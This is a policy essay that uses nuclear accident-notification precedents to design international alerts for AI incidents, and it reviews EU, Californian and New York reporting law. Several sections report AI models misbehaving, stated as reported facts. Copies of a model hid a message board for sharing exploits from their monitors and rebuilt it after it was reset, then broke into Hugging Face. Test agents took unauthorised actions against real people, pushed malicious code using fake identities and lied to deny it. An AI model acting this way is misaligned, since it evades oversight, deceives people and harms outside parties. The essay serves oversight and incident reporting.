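The convention sets no deadline in hours and doesn't let the IAEA demand an answer about a rumour, as WHO can. A country may give details in confidence, which limits what recipients may do with them. The convention sets no penalties for failing to report. Parties that disagree must negotiate, and after a year either may take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a country can opt out of both when it joins. A country without nuclear activities can't rely on being warned by a nuclear neighbour outside the treaty, so the IAEA must, on request, study how to set up radiation monitoring in the non-nuclear country.

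The convention's list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Countries may report other nuclear accidents voluntarily, and the five states with acknowledged nuclear arsenals in 1986 pledged to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Several governments had wanted such reporting to be compulsory. Blix called the final text "the common denominator that was achievable today".

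This trigger would probably not have produced a warning in April 1986. Boris Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, said the delay occurred because officials did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that contamination would leave the country. Officials who believed this could have concluded in good faith that they had no duty to report, but they could also have claimed to believe it when they did not.

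The Netherlands had suggested a better trigger, asking countries to report voluntarily every nuclear accident that led to an emergency response outside the site. The Soviet authorities began evacuating residents 36 hours after the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says*, so the Dutch condition would have been met most of a day before the alarm at Forsmark. Officials also know when they have ordered an evacuation, without having to forecast the weather or guess what another country would consider significant. The conference referred the proposal to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

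### The centre in Vienna

Each party and the IAEA must name a contact point that is available at all times. The IAEA's contact point is its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna. Countries send it their reports mainly through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The IAEA launched the site during the Fukushima accident in 2011 to replace two older systems, so that officials would have only one place to look in an emergency.

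USIE, the IAEA's website for reporting nuclear and radiological emergencies, has more than 1,400 registered users from over 150 countries and 19 international organisations, according to *USIE 20 Years of 24/7 Secure Nuclear and Radiological Emergency Communication*. Governments and organisations choose which officials may use the site, which encrypts their reports. When an official fills in a standard form, the system alerts the IAEA, and other users receive an alert when the report is published. Users can also request help and find up-to-date contacts on the site. A separate copy of the site for exercises reduces the risk that somebody will mistake a drill for an accident.

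In addition to official reports, the centre receives warnings from an IAEA notification system for hazards, such as earthquakes and floods, that could damage a nuclear site (IAEA, 2025). On the day of the Fukushima accident, the agency's seismic specialists told the centre about the earthquake within two hours, and the centre contacted Japan. But the IAEA does not run a worldwide radiation alarm. Its shared map of radiation readings helps countries choose protective measures during an emergency, but it does not automatically report unusual levels (World Nuclear News, *International radiation mapping system launched by IAEA*).

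The agency's exercises have three levels. The simplest check whether contact points answer, the next rehearse particular tasks such as completing forms or requesting help, and the largest simulate a whole emergency. In June 2025, more than 75 countries spent 36 hours responding to a simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The scenario included cyber threats and simulated social media, and Bulgaria and Moldova had to coordinate their protective measures with Romania's.

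### Why Fukushima's rating came too late

The public usually learns how serious a nuclear accident is from its rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. The scale runs from 0, for events without safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

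Raters assess the effects on people and the environment, the loss of control over radioactive material inside the facility, and the failure of safety layers. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. A near miss that harms nobody can still reach level 3 if almost no safety layers remain to prevent an accident. The country where the event occurs sets the rating, usually through its nuclear regulator. The IAEA publishes ratings and advises on the method, but does not set them.

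On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the reactor cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Japanese regulator changed its provisional rating of the accident's severity three times.

| Date in 2011 | Situation | Provisional rating |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Cooling fails; the government evacuates people within 3 km | 3 |
| 12 March | Explosion at the first reactor building; the evacuation zone grows to 20 km | 4 |
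| 18 March | Two more reactor buildings have exploded, and three reactors have damaged cores | 5 |
| 12 April | Officials have estimated the total release | 7 |

The rating rose in April because Japanese officials had finally estimated how much radioactive material had escaped, mostly in March, not because the plant had become more dangerous. The regulator estimated the release at 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 or its equivalent in other substances (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second). Level 7 begins at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels, so the release was far above the threshold, but nobody could measure it while it was happening. France's nuclear safety authority had already said on 15 March that the accident deserved a 6.

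A rating based on total harm is useful for comparing accidents afterwards, but it is a poor alarm because the information needed to assign the highest levels arrives last. The Fukushima accident was not rated 7, the highest level, until a month after it began. Japan's government ordered the first evacuations because it knew within hours that cooling had failed. The equivalent for an AI system that is breaking into computers would be to send an alert when the developer loses control of it, before anyone has counted the victims.

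### The ruthenium cloud and the test-ban stations

In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in the air. Many belonged to the Ring of Five, an informal network of specialists who compare unusual readings by email. The amounts were harmless in Europe, but no country had reported a release. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of an event that could explain the readings, and none said they did.

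The laboratories found almost nothing but ruthenium in the cloud. A damaged reactor would have released many other substances, so this suggested a plant that processes spent nuclear fuel. In November, the French radiation institute IRSN used the readings and weather data to trace the source to an area between the Volga river and the Ural mountains. Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant is in the southern Urals, and the Russian weather service had measured very high levels nearby. Mayak's owner, the state company Rosatom, denied responsibility. In 2019, an international team led by Olivier Masson published more than 1,300 measurements and also concluded that the source was probably a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, but no state has accepted responsibility.

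There is strong evidence that the release came from Mayak, but it does not show that Russia broke the convention. A country has to report a release only if it could affect safety in another country, and this one fell below that threshold. IRSN estimated that an accident of the same size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres. The Dutch trigger of 1986, under which a country would have to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the site, would therefore have been more likely to cover it. Even then, a government could have avoided the duty to report by taking no protective measures.

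A much larger set of instruments exists to detect nuclear explosions. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. An organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built most of the treaty's planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Seismic stations detect ground vibrations, underwater microphones and infrasound detectors pick up explosions in the sea and the air, and 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, and it tracked radioactive material from Fukushima around the northern hemisphere.

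The organisation sends the data and its analyses to all its member states, but leaves them to judge whether somebody has tested a weapon. This arrangement has helped governments that distrust one another accept the same measurements, because no official in Vienna has to accuse anyone. The same arrangement would suit an AI alert system. A technical body could report that a model had produced working attack code under stated conditions, and governments could draw their own conclusions about the developer.

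### Looking for a radiation sensor for AI

Sweden's air samplers worked because radioactive material left the site whether or not the Soviet government wanted it to, its composition showed what kind of accident had occurred, and the wind showed roughly where. No known source of evidence about AI has all three properties, but some have one or two.

Large computing facilities are the most visible part of AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that training a frontier model depends on huge, expensive infrastructure and on chips from very few suppliers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield expected the largest training run of 2030 to need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. A facility that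 size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

Inspectors could also look for unreported training inside known data centres. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets.

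That protection also makes the method weak as an alarm, because it can show that somebody is training a large model but not that the model is dangerous or out of control. It is closer to a satellite photograph of a reactor than to a radiation reading. Belfield also acknowledges that the approach depends on frontier models continuing to need concentrated computing power. Better algorithms, or methods for spreading a training run over many sites, would weaken it.

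Testing publicly available models is more like taking an air sample, because a government institute in any country can buy access to a model and measure what it does without the developer's cooperation. If the institute finds a dangerous ability, it also knows which developer made the model. But this method doesn't cover models that developers use only internally.

Damage also leaves traces, for example in the logs of companies under attack. Hugging Face detected its intruders without help from OpenAI, much as Forsmark detected the fallout without help from Moscow. But Swedish researchers could work out what they were dealing with from the ratios of radioactive substances, and Hugging Face had no equivalent evidence. An AI agent can use the same tools as a human intruder and route its traffic through other countries.

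The comparison with nuclear accidents fails completely for a dangerous AI ability that nobody has used. A model that could help design a biological weapon emits nothing while it sits on a server. The developer may learn of the danger from an evaluation, but other countries have no instrument that could detect it. A state that misreports or conceals a nuclear accident risks contradiction by its neighbours' measurements, whereas a developer that kept quiet about a test result would mainly risk exposure by its own employees and any outside evaluators it had let in.

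### Learning from near misses

Radiation sensors are similarly limited because they detect releases but not the broken valves and bad decisions that come before them, so the nuclear industry has separate arrangements for sharing information about those problems.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed why nuclear plants need to hear about problems at other plants. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised what was happening in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover the core under other conditions, but the warning did not reach the plants that used the design. Three Mile Island was one of them. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open there, operators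 made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor core melted.

Regulators now exchange such cases through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency run together. A national coordinator, usually at the regulator, writes up an event, its causes and its lessons for other plants. Only participants can read the full reports, which makes it easier to be candid about mistakes. The IAEA runs a similar system for research reactors, and another with the Nuclear Energy Agency for fuel plants. The fuel plant system had 41 participating countries in 2025, two more than a year before. These reports follow an investigation and may take months, so they can't replace urgent notices.

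Plant operators have their own channel, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They founded it in Moscow in 1989, after Chernobyl convinced them that a disaster at one company's plant could damage all the others. Its members run commercial nuclear plants around the world, including in Russia, China and the United States. They send one another reports on events, and teams of engineers from other companies visit each plant to review how it works. WANO keeps the reviews confidential. An American body with the same purpose, founded after Three Mile Island, has additional leverage because the industry's mutual insurer considers its assessments when setting premiums.

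AI developers could copy this arrangement without waiting for a treaty. They too share a reputation, since an accident with one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But frontier developers compete for the same customers, while nuclear operators mostly sell electricity in separate local markets and lose little by helping one another. A candid account of how a model escaped its safeguards could reveal a developer's training methods to rivals.

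Sharing a lesson does not ensure that anyone applies it. In December 1999, a storm flooded the Blayais nuclear plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The event was well known in the industry. In 2011, Tokyo Electric Power still had most of Fukushima's emergency generators and switchgear in basements, where the tsunami flooded them. The World Association of Nuclear Operators could not have forced the company to move the equipment, and because the association's reviews were confidential, outsiders could not use them to press for changes.

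### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Researchers disagree about how much AI policy can learn from the nuclear experience. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it and collected the main criticisms of the analogy. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies develop much of it, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably.

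Hatz replies that many of the reviewed works do not depend on a close resemblance between AI and nuclear technology. Some use nuclear history to learn what would fail. In 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control, and the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. One work concludes that rivals will also reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Others use the history to show that governments have seriously considered very ambitious proposals in the years after a shock. This defence is persuasive, but it justifies studying nuclear institutions more than copying them.

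Most of the criticisms concern weapons and the control of materials, and they apply less to accident warnings. Inspection requires governments to let foreigners into sensitive sites, agree on what the inspectors may see and decide what happens to a country that cheats. Under the Early Notification Convention, a country reports on itself, using its own judgement, and can keep the details confidential. Fifty countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed it the day it was adopted, during the Cold War. Belfield notes that the wider nuclear regime took decades to build, and expects an international AI agency with powers to audit data centres to take as long. A duty to notify other countries of AI accidents could come much sooner.

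However, two of the criticisms still apply to notification. The convention could list the facilities it covers because there are only a few kinds, but a list of AI systems that might cause an emergency would be long and soon out of date. Detection matters even more. Governments can accept a treaty without penalties partly because other countries will detect a large release anyway. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had found the fallout. A promise to report AI emergencies is less reliable if developers and governments expect unreported ones to go unnoticed.

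An AI notice may also give away more than a nuclear one. A report that a certain kind of request makes a model write attack code partly tells readers how to get such code, whereas a report of a reactor leak, with the wind direction and the amount, does not teach anyone to build a reactor. Hatz describes research by Ding on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A short notice that something has gone wrong needs much less trust than a full technical account, and the convention already separates the two.

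## Deciding what triggers an alert

Nobody can report every odd thing an AI model does, so an alert system needs a trigger. Its designers have to decide whether harm must occur before an alert is sent, and whether the trigger depends on a numerical threshold or on somebody's judgement.

### Before harm or after it

A trigger that requires harm is easier to enforce, because a death or a blackout is hard to deny and a regulator can show that the company should have reported it. It also keeps the number of reports small. But the reports come late: in the invented case of the water pumps, nobody would have to report anything until a pump had failed. An earlier trigger gives people time to act, but someone has to judge how likely the harm is, and that person usually works for the company that made the model.

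Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had a warning that no rule based on harm would have required it to share. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes the reconstruction that two OpenAI employees presented at a security conference in August 2026. Copies of an unreleased model, working on separate tests, had begun using an internal software store as a message board to post working exploits for one another. OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and an unrelated outage exposed the board only about two months later. OpenAI reset the board and closed the holes that had made it possible. Within two days, a model that was still running had rebuilt it, and the renewed sharing eventually led to the break-in.

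Gomez and colleagues argue for issuing an alert before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Their precedent is the short list of diseases in the health regulations for which a single case is enough to trigger an alert.

### What the law requires in December 2026

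The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly frontier models, and requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days for these reports. In the United States, the main duties come from two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

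| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Probably binds almost nobody until December 2027 |
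| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity breaches; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The duty binds, and the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026; the Code is voluntary |
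| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
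| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU has postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems, which complicates the status of Article 73. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product law. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not formally cover it. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rule for classifying systems as high-risk.

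Even once Article 73 takes effect, it may reveal less about AI incidents than its wording suggests. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a proposal under which sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, would have to file only reports on fundamental rights under the article. A water company would then report an AI-caused outage under cybersecurity law, perhaps to officials who have no reason to ask which model was involved.

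Under the Code, a company's first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role, along with what the company has done and what it recommends that authorities do. The company may leave gaps if it notes them. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadline for the first report is counted from when the company knows, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. OpenAI took several days to realise that the agents inside Hugging Face were its own, so even a report that met the five-day deadline could have arrived more than a week after the break-in began.

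These deadlines suit a regulator's investigation, but all except perhaps California's 24-hour rule are too long for an alert that recipients have only hours to act on. The developer in the pump case would not have to file an incident report under any of the four, because its tester found a dangerous ability before anyone had used it. The Code asks for data on near misses only as background to a serious incident. No binding AI law requires companies to report near misses as such, according to Gomez and colleagues.

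New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own initiative, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Later amendments replaced most of that text with language from California's law but kept a much shorter reporting deadline. New York will therefore hear about incidents sooner than California, but about fewer kinds of incident than the June bill covered.

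### Numbers or judgement

California's law defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident would kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. A company can tell whether it has crossed these thresholds, but a lot of harm falls below them, such as Gomez and colleagues' example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

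The EU definition has the opposite fault. Before a company can use a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a trigger, it has to list those obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out how a breach would show up in its own data. "Serious harm" to someone's health is nearly as hard for a developer to measure.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, takes a middle course. Its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, at least two EU countries affected, and losses above €100,000. A bank can measure these fairly quickly. An AI developer could count the accounts that received a dangerous answer, but not the people those users went on to harm.

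Numbers also tend to arrive late, as they did at Fukushima, so they suit follow-up reports better than first notices. A better test for a first notice would be whether the developer has already treated the event as an emergency, for example by withdrawing a model, cutting off its internet access or declaring a security incident. The developer knows at once whether it has done any of these things. The Netherlands proposed a trigger of this kind for nuclear accidents in 1986. A developer could avoid the duty to report by doing nothing, so this trigger would have to supplement the others.

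### Eight criteria and ten cases

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They began with 27 possible criteria from AI law and from older systems in health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and kept those that several sources shared. A companion paper contains the full descriptions. Assessors take the criteria in this order:

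1. **AI causation.** Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. **Scope.** Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. **Immediate escalation.** Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leave secure storage without permission, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. **Pattern.** Did earlier incidents within a set period have the same root cause? If so, assessors treat them as one.
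5. **Harm.** What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic?
6. **Spread across borders.** Does containing the incident require countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversible harm.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries have to coordinate a response, "alert" calls for sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An incident is escalated if it meets the third criterion or if it combines severe harm with spread across borders. Near misses and less serious incidents that matter to other countries generally lead to an alert.

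The procedure leaves out intent because assessors rarely know it when they first sort reports. It also gives no separate weight to how novel an event is or how autonomously the AI system acted.

The researchers then applied the criteria to ten cases, asking what evidence would have been available at different times and which changes in the facts would have altered the result.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
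| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| ChatGPT users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
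| A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
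| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used generative AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Russian network planted disinformation in material used to train chatbots | Escalate |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events that plainly involved AI, such as the hacking campaign. The ricin case exposes a weakness in their order. Help with a biological or chemical weapon would call for immediate escalation, but the question about AI's role comes first, and investigators often can't answer it in the first days. Public health officials must assess a dangerous outbreak even when they don't know its cause. An alert system for AI could similarly keep such a case open instead of discarding it.

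The severity scale also caused problems. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category on their quantified scale, but that both cases escalated once assessors considered many small harms together. Both escalations therefore seem to have depended more on the assessors' judgement than on the scale.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are too few to represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have reached different results. They were also testing criteria they had written themselves. They chose well-known or deliberately difficult cases and did not run the criteria on a large batch of ordinary reports, so the exercise can reveal missed incidents but not how many unnecessary alerts the criteria would trigger.

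### Harms that no single event reveals

From these cases and a comparison with existing law, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause rules to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** California's rule on a model that deceives its developer is the only trigger they found in either SB 53 or the EU Act that clearly works without it.
- **Judging each incident alone.** One fake image may be a minor case, but millions of them are not. DORA requires banks to combine failures with the same root cause, whereas SB 53 refers to "a single incident".
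- **Using legal thresholds that nobody can test.** The EU's fundamental-rights category is an example.
- **Looking for events when the harm is continuous.** Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear beginning or end, so there may never be an incident to report.

The fourth pattern is the hardest to fix with a better definition. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These users live in many countries and new cases appear every week, so a rule based on harm and spread across borders would always be met. Excluding continuing harms from the rule would avoid a useless permanent alert but miss a serious problem.

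Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from finance. Banks expect some fraud, measure its usual level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set limits for sudden spikes, sustained increases or particular levels. For example, if the share of ChatGPT users showing these signs rose from 0.07% to 0.1% and the number of users stayed the same, more than 200,000 additional people would show them each week. A monitor could detect that change without anyone proving what had happened to a particular user.

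The method does not set an acceptable starting level of harm. A tolerance based only on change would treat half a million affected people as normal, so the method also needs an absolute limit. Developers also measure different things. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has studied "disempowerment potential" in conversations, and both have published occasional snapshots. Until they use common measures, each company will in effect choose its own baseline.

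### The UK test in July 2026

The researchers assessed the law as it stood in April 2026, three months before a test at the UK AI Security Institute produced a good case on which to try their criteria. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by AI agents at a cybersecurity challenge. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten of the attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Claude agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

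Different people learned of this at different times.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The conduct begins, and the institute does not notice |
| Between 25 and 28 July | A member of the public identifies the code as malicious and warns others on the project's page |
| 28 July | The institute's security staff detect unusual data transfers, and the team stops the tests within an hour |
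| Between 28 July and 4 August | The institute tells GitHub, which hosts the project |
| By 4 August | Anthropic knows, and comments on the incident |
| 4 August | The institute informs the public |

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a timeline from the institute's technical paper. It shows that a stranger recognised the attack and warned of it publicly while the agent was still at work. The agent then denied the accusation and used a second false identity to support its denial. The warning was on a software page that the institute was not watching. The institute's published account does not give a date for telling Anthropic or OpenAI, although Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic. The account also does not mention notifying other governments or their institutes.

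Under the eight criteria, AI's role in the incident is clear, but whether the incident is in scope is harder to decide. Gomez and colleagues add no new exclusions but accept those in existing law. If assessors counted the EU's exemption for testing as one of these, they would discard the incident at the second step.

If the researchers continued, they would have to decide whether this was a loss of control. The agents acted without permission for up to three days, but the team stopped them within an hour of noticing. The incident would count as a loss of control, and escalate at once, if "control" means directing what a model does, but not if it means being able to stop the model. The coding agent that attacked a maintainer led only to an alert, which suggests that the researchers would count only the inability to stop a model as a loss of control.

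Under the fourth criterion, assessors would look for similar incidents. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) records that on 30 July the company reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An assessor would have seen at most one earlier example on 28 July, but a pattern two days later.

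The remaining questions are easier to answer. The incident caused no severe or irreversible harm, and the institute could contain it by working with GitHub, without help from another government. But it was a near miss, and it was relevant to others. The institute acknowledges that some attacks failed narrowly and that its test settings had been common among evaluators. On the narrow reading of control, the incident triggers an alert.

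Such an alert could have gone out on 28 July, when the institute declared a security incident, but the public announcement came seven days later. A few sentences advising other evaluators to restrict internet access and check their records would have been enough. The institute could have sent them without knowing whether the agent believed its targets were real, which it had still not settled when it published its report.

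None of the four legal duties clearly required a report. The institute is neither a developer nor a provider. Anthropic is both, but nobody had suffered the kind of harm that the EU definition requires. California's rule on deception applies when a model deceives its own developer, but this model had tried to deceive a software maintainer.

### Tests and internal use

Developers look for the most dangerous abilities before they release a model, when the law applies least. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. On this view, Article 55 applies only to providers of models already on the market.

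There are several replies to the argument for an exemption. LexisNexis points to a Commission document recognising that some duties on general-purpose models apply during development. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, reads the exemption as ending with any deployment, including use inside the company, though it considers it uncertain how the exemption applies to general-purpose models. The argument also weakens when a company tests a model it has already released, since that testing no longer takes place before the model reaches the market.

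The Commission may soon have to take a position. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

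On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Its unnamed sources suggested that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

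That theory is more promising than a claim that the companies reported too late, because the Act expects a provider to assess a model's risks before releasing it, whereas the duty to report applies only if there has been a serious incident. But even if the theory succeeded, it would not create an early warning. The formal requests went out in October, more than two months after the incidents became public, and a fine would come later still. Küsters suggests that the Commission use the Code or new guidance to explain how companies should report serious incidents during testing, and draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones.

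A new rule would need careful wording, because the summer's incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. In Anthropic's cases, an outside company's test environment gave models internet access by mistake, and in the UK test the institute had granted access on purpose. A duty to report "escapes" would cover only OpenAI's incident, while a duty to report any unauthorised action by a model against people or systems outside the test would cover all of them.

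California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The summaries are useful for supervision but not for alerts, because a danger that emerges just after one summary could go unmentioned until the next.

### Capability thresholds

Another approach is to send an alert when a model becomes able to do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used the ability. The simplest version measures the computation used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has reached or will reach that level. This threshold can trigger an alert before any harm occurs, and it leaves little room for argument.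 But it measures a model's size rather than its abilities, and better training methods let smaller models acquire the same abilities.

Tests of particular abilities measure the danger more directly. An institute might trigger an alert when a model can complete a realistic network attack on its own or give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The Code already asks companies to define "systemic risk tiers" for their models, but each company sets its own, so the same test result could cross a threshold at one company and not at another. If crossing a threshold also triggered an international alert, companies would have a reason to set their thresholds higher or test less thoroughly. Common thresholds would reduce the inconsistency and leave companies less room to raise their own, and outside testing would reduce the risk of weak tests.

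A threshold also stops being useful once every new model exceeds it. The first model able to carry out a long cyberattack deserves an alert, but the twentieth probably does not, unless it is much cheaper or its developer releases the weights for anyone to download. An alert should therefore require a first crossing, a large increase in ability, or wider access to an ability that few people had before. Improvements after release also matter, because better tools can let an existing model do things it could not do in its original tests.

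Alerts based on judgement can cover dangers that fixed thresholds miss. The EU's scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, describes how the Commission planned to rely on such alerts before it gained its full powers. The panel can send an alert before a model reaches a set test score or harms anyone, but it must first learn of the danger, and companies hold most of the evidence.

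### Too many alerts

The main objection to early triggers is that they could flood the system with reports. After its test incidents, Anthropic searched its records for others. It says a first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed these and found the four incidents the company already knew about, and no others as serious. A rule requiring a report for every sign of internet access would have produced more than two million reports for each of those four incidents.

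Küsters raises the same difficulty about monitoring a model's written reasoning. Some of OpenAI's agents apparently recognised that their actions were illegitimate, but signs of such recognition are of little use if they also appear in vast numbers of harmless runs. Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when real dangers are rare.

This is a good argument against passing raw signals to other countries, but a weaker one against early triggers in general. Anthropic reduced millions of flags to four cases using only its own records and a second automated check. A developer can do that work before it reports, as long as the rule sets a time limit so that the developer can't use checking as an excuse not to report.

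An alert system could also set separate thresholds for mandatory and voluntary reports. Mandatory reports would cover a short list of easily recognised events, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, unauthorised action against outsiders, or a first crossing of an agreed capability threshold. Reporters could send anything else that worried them to a national office, which would not have to forward it. Grouping related events would reduce the workload further. The Code already lets companies combine similar incidents in one report. The UK institute describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, so they would have needed only one report.

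## Deciding who is trusted to raise an alert

A national office that accepts voluntary reports will hear from many people it knows nothing about, and a duty officer who gets a call at night can't investigate the caller first. The office can avoid this problem by choosing trusted reporters, people or organizations whose alerts the system has agreed in advance to receive and act on. It needs a way to choose them that doesn't depend on fame or connections.

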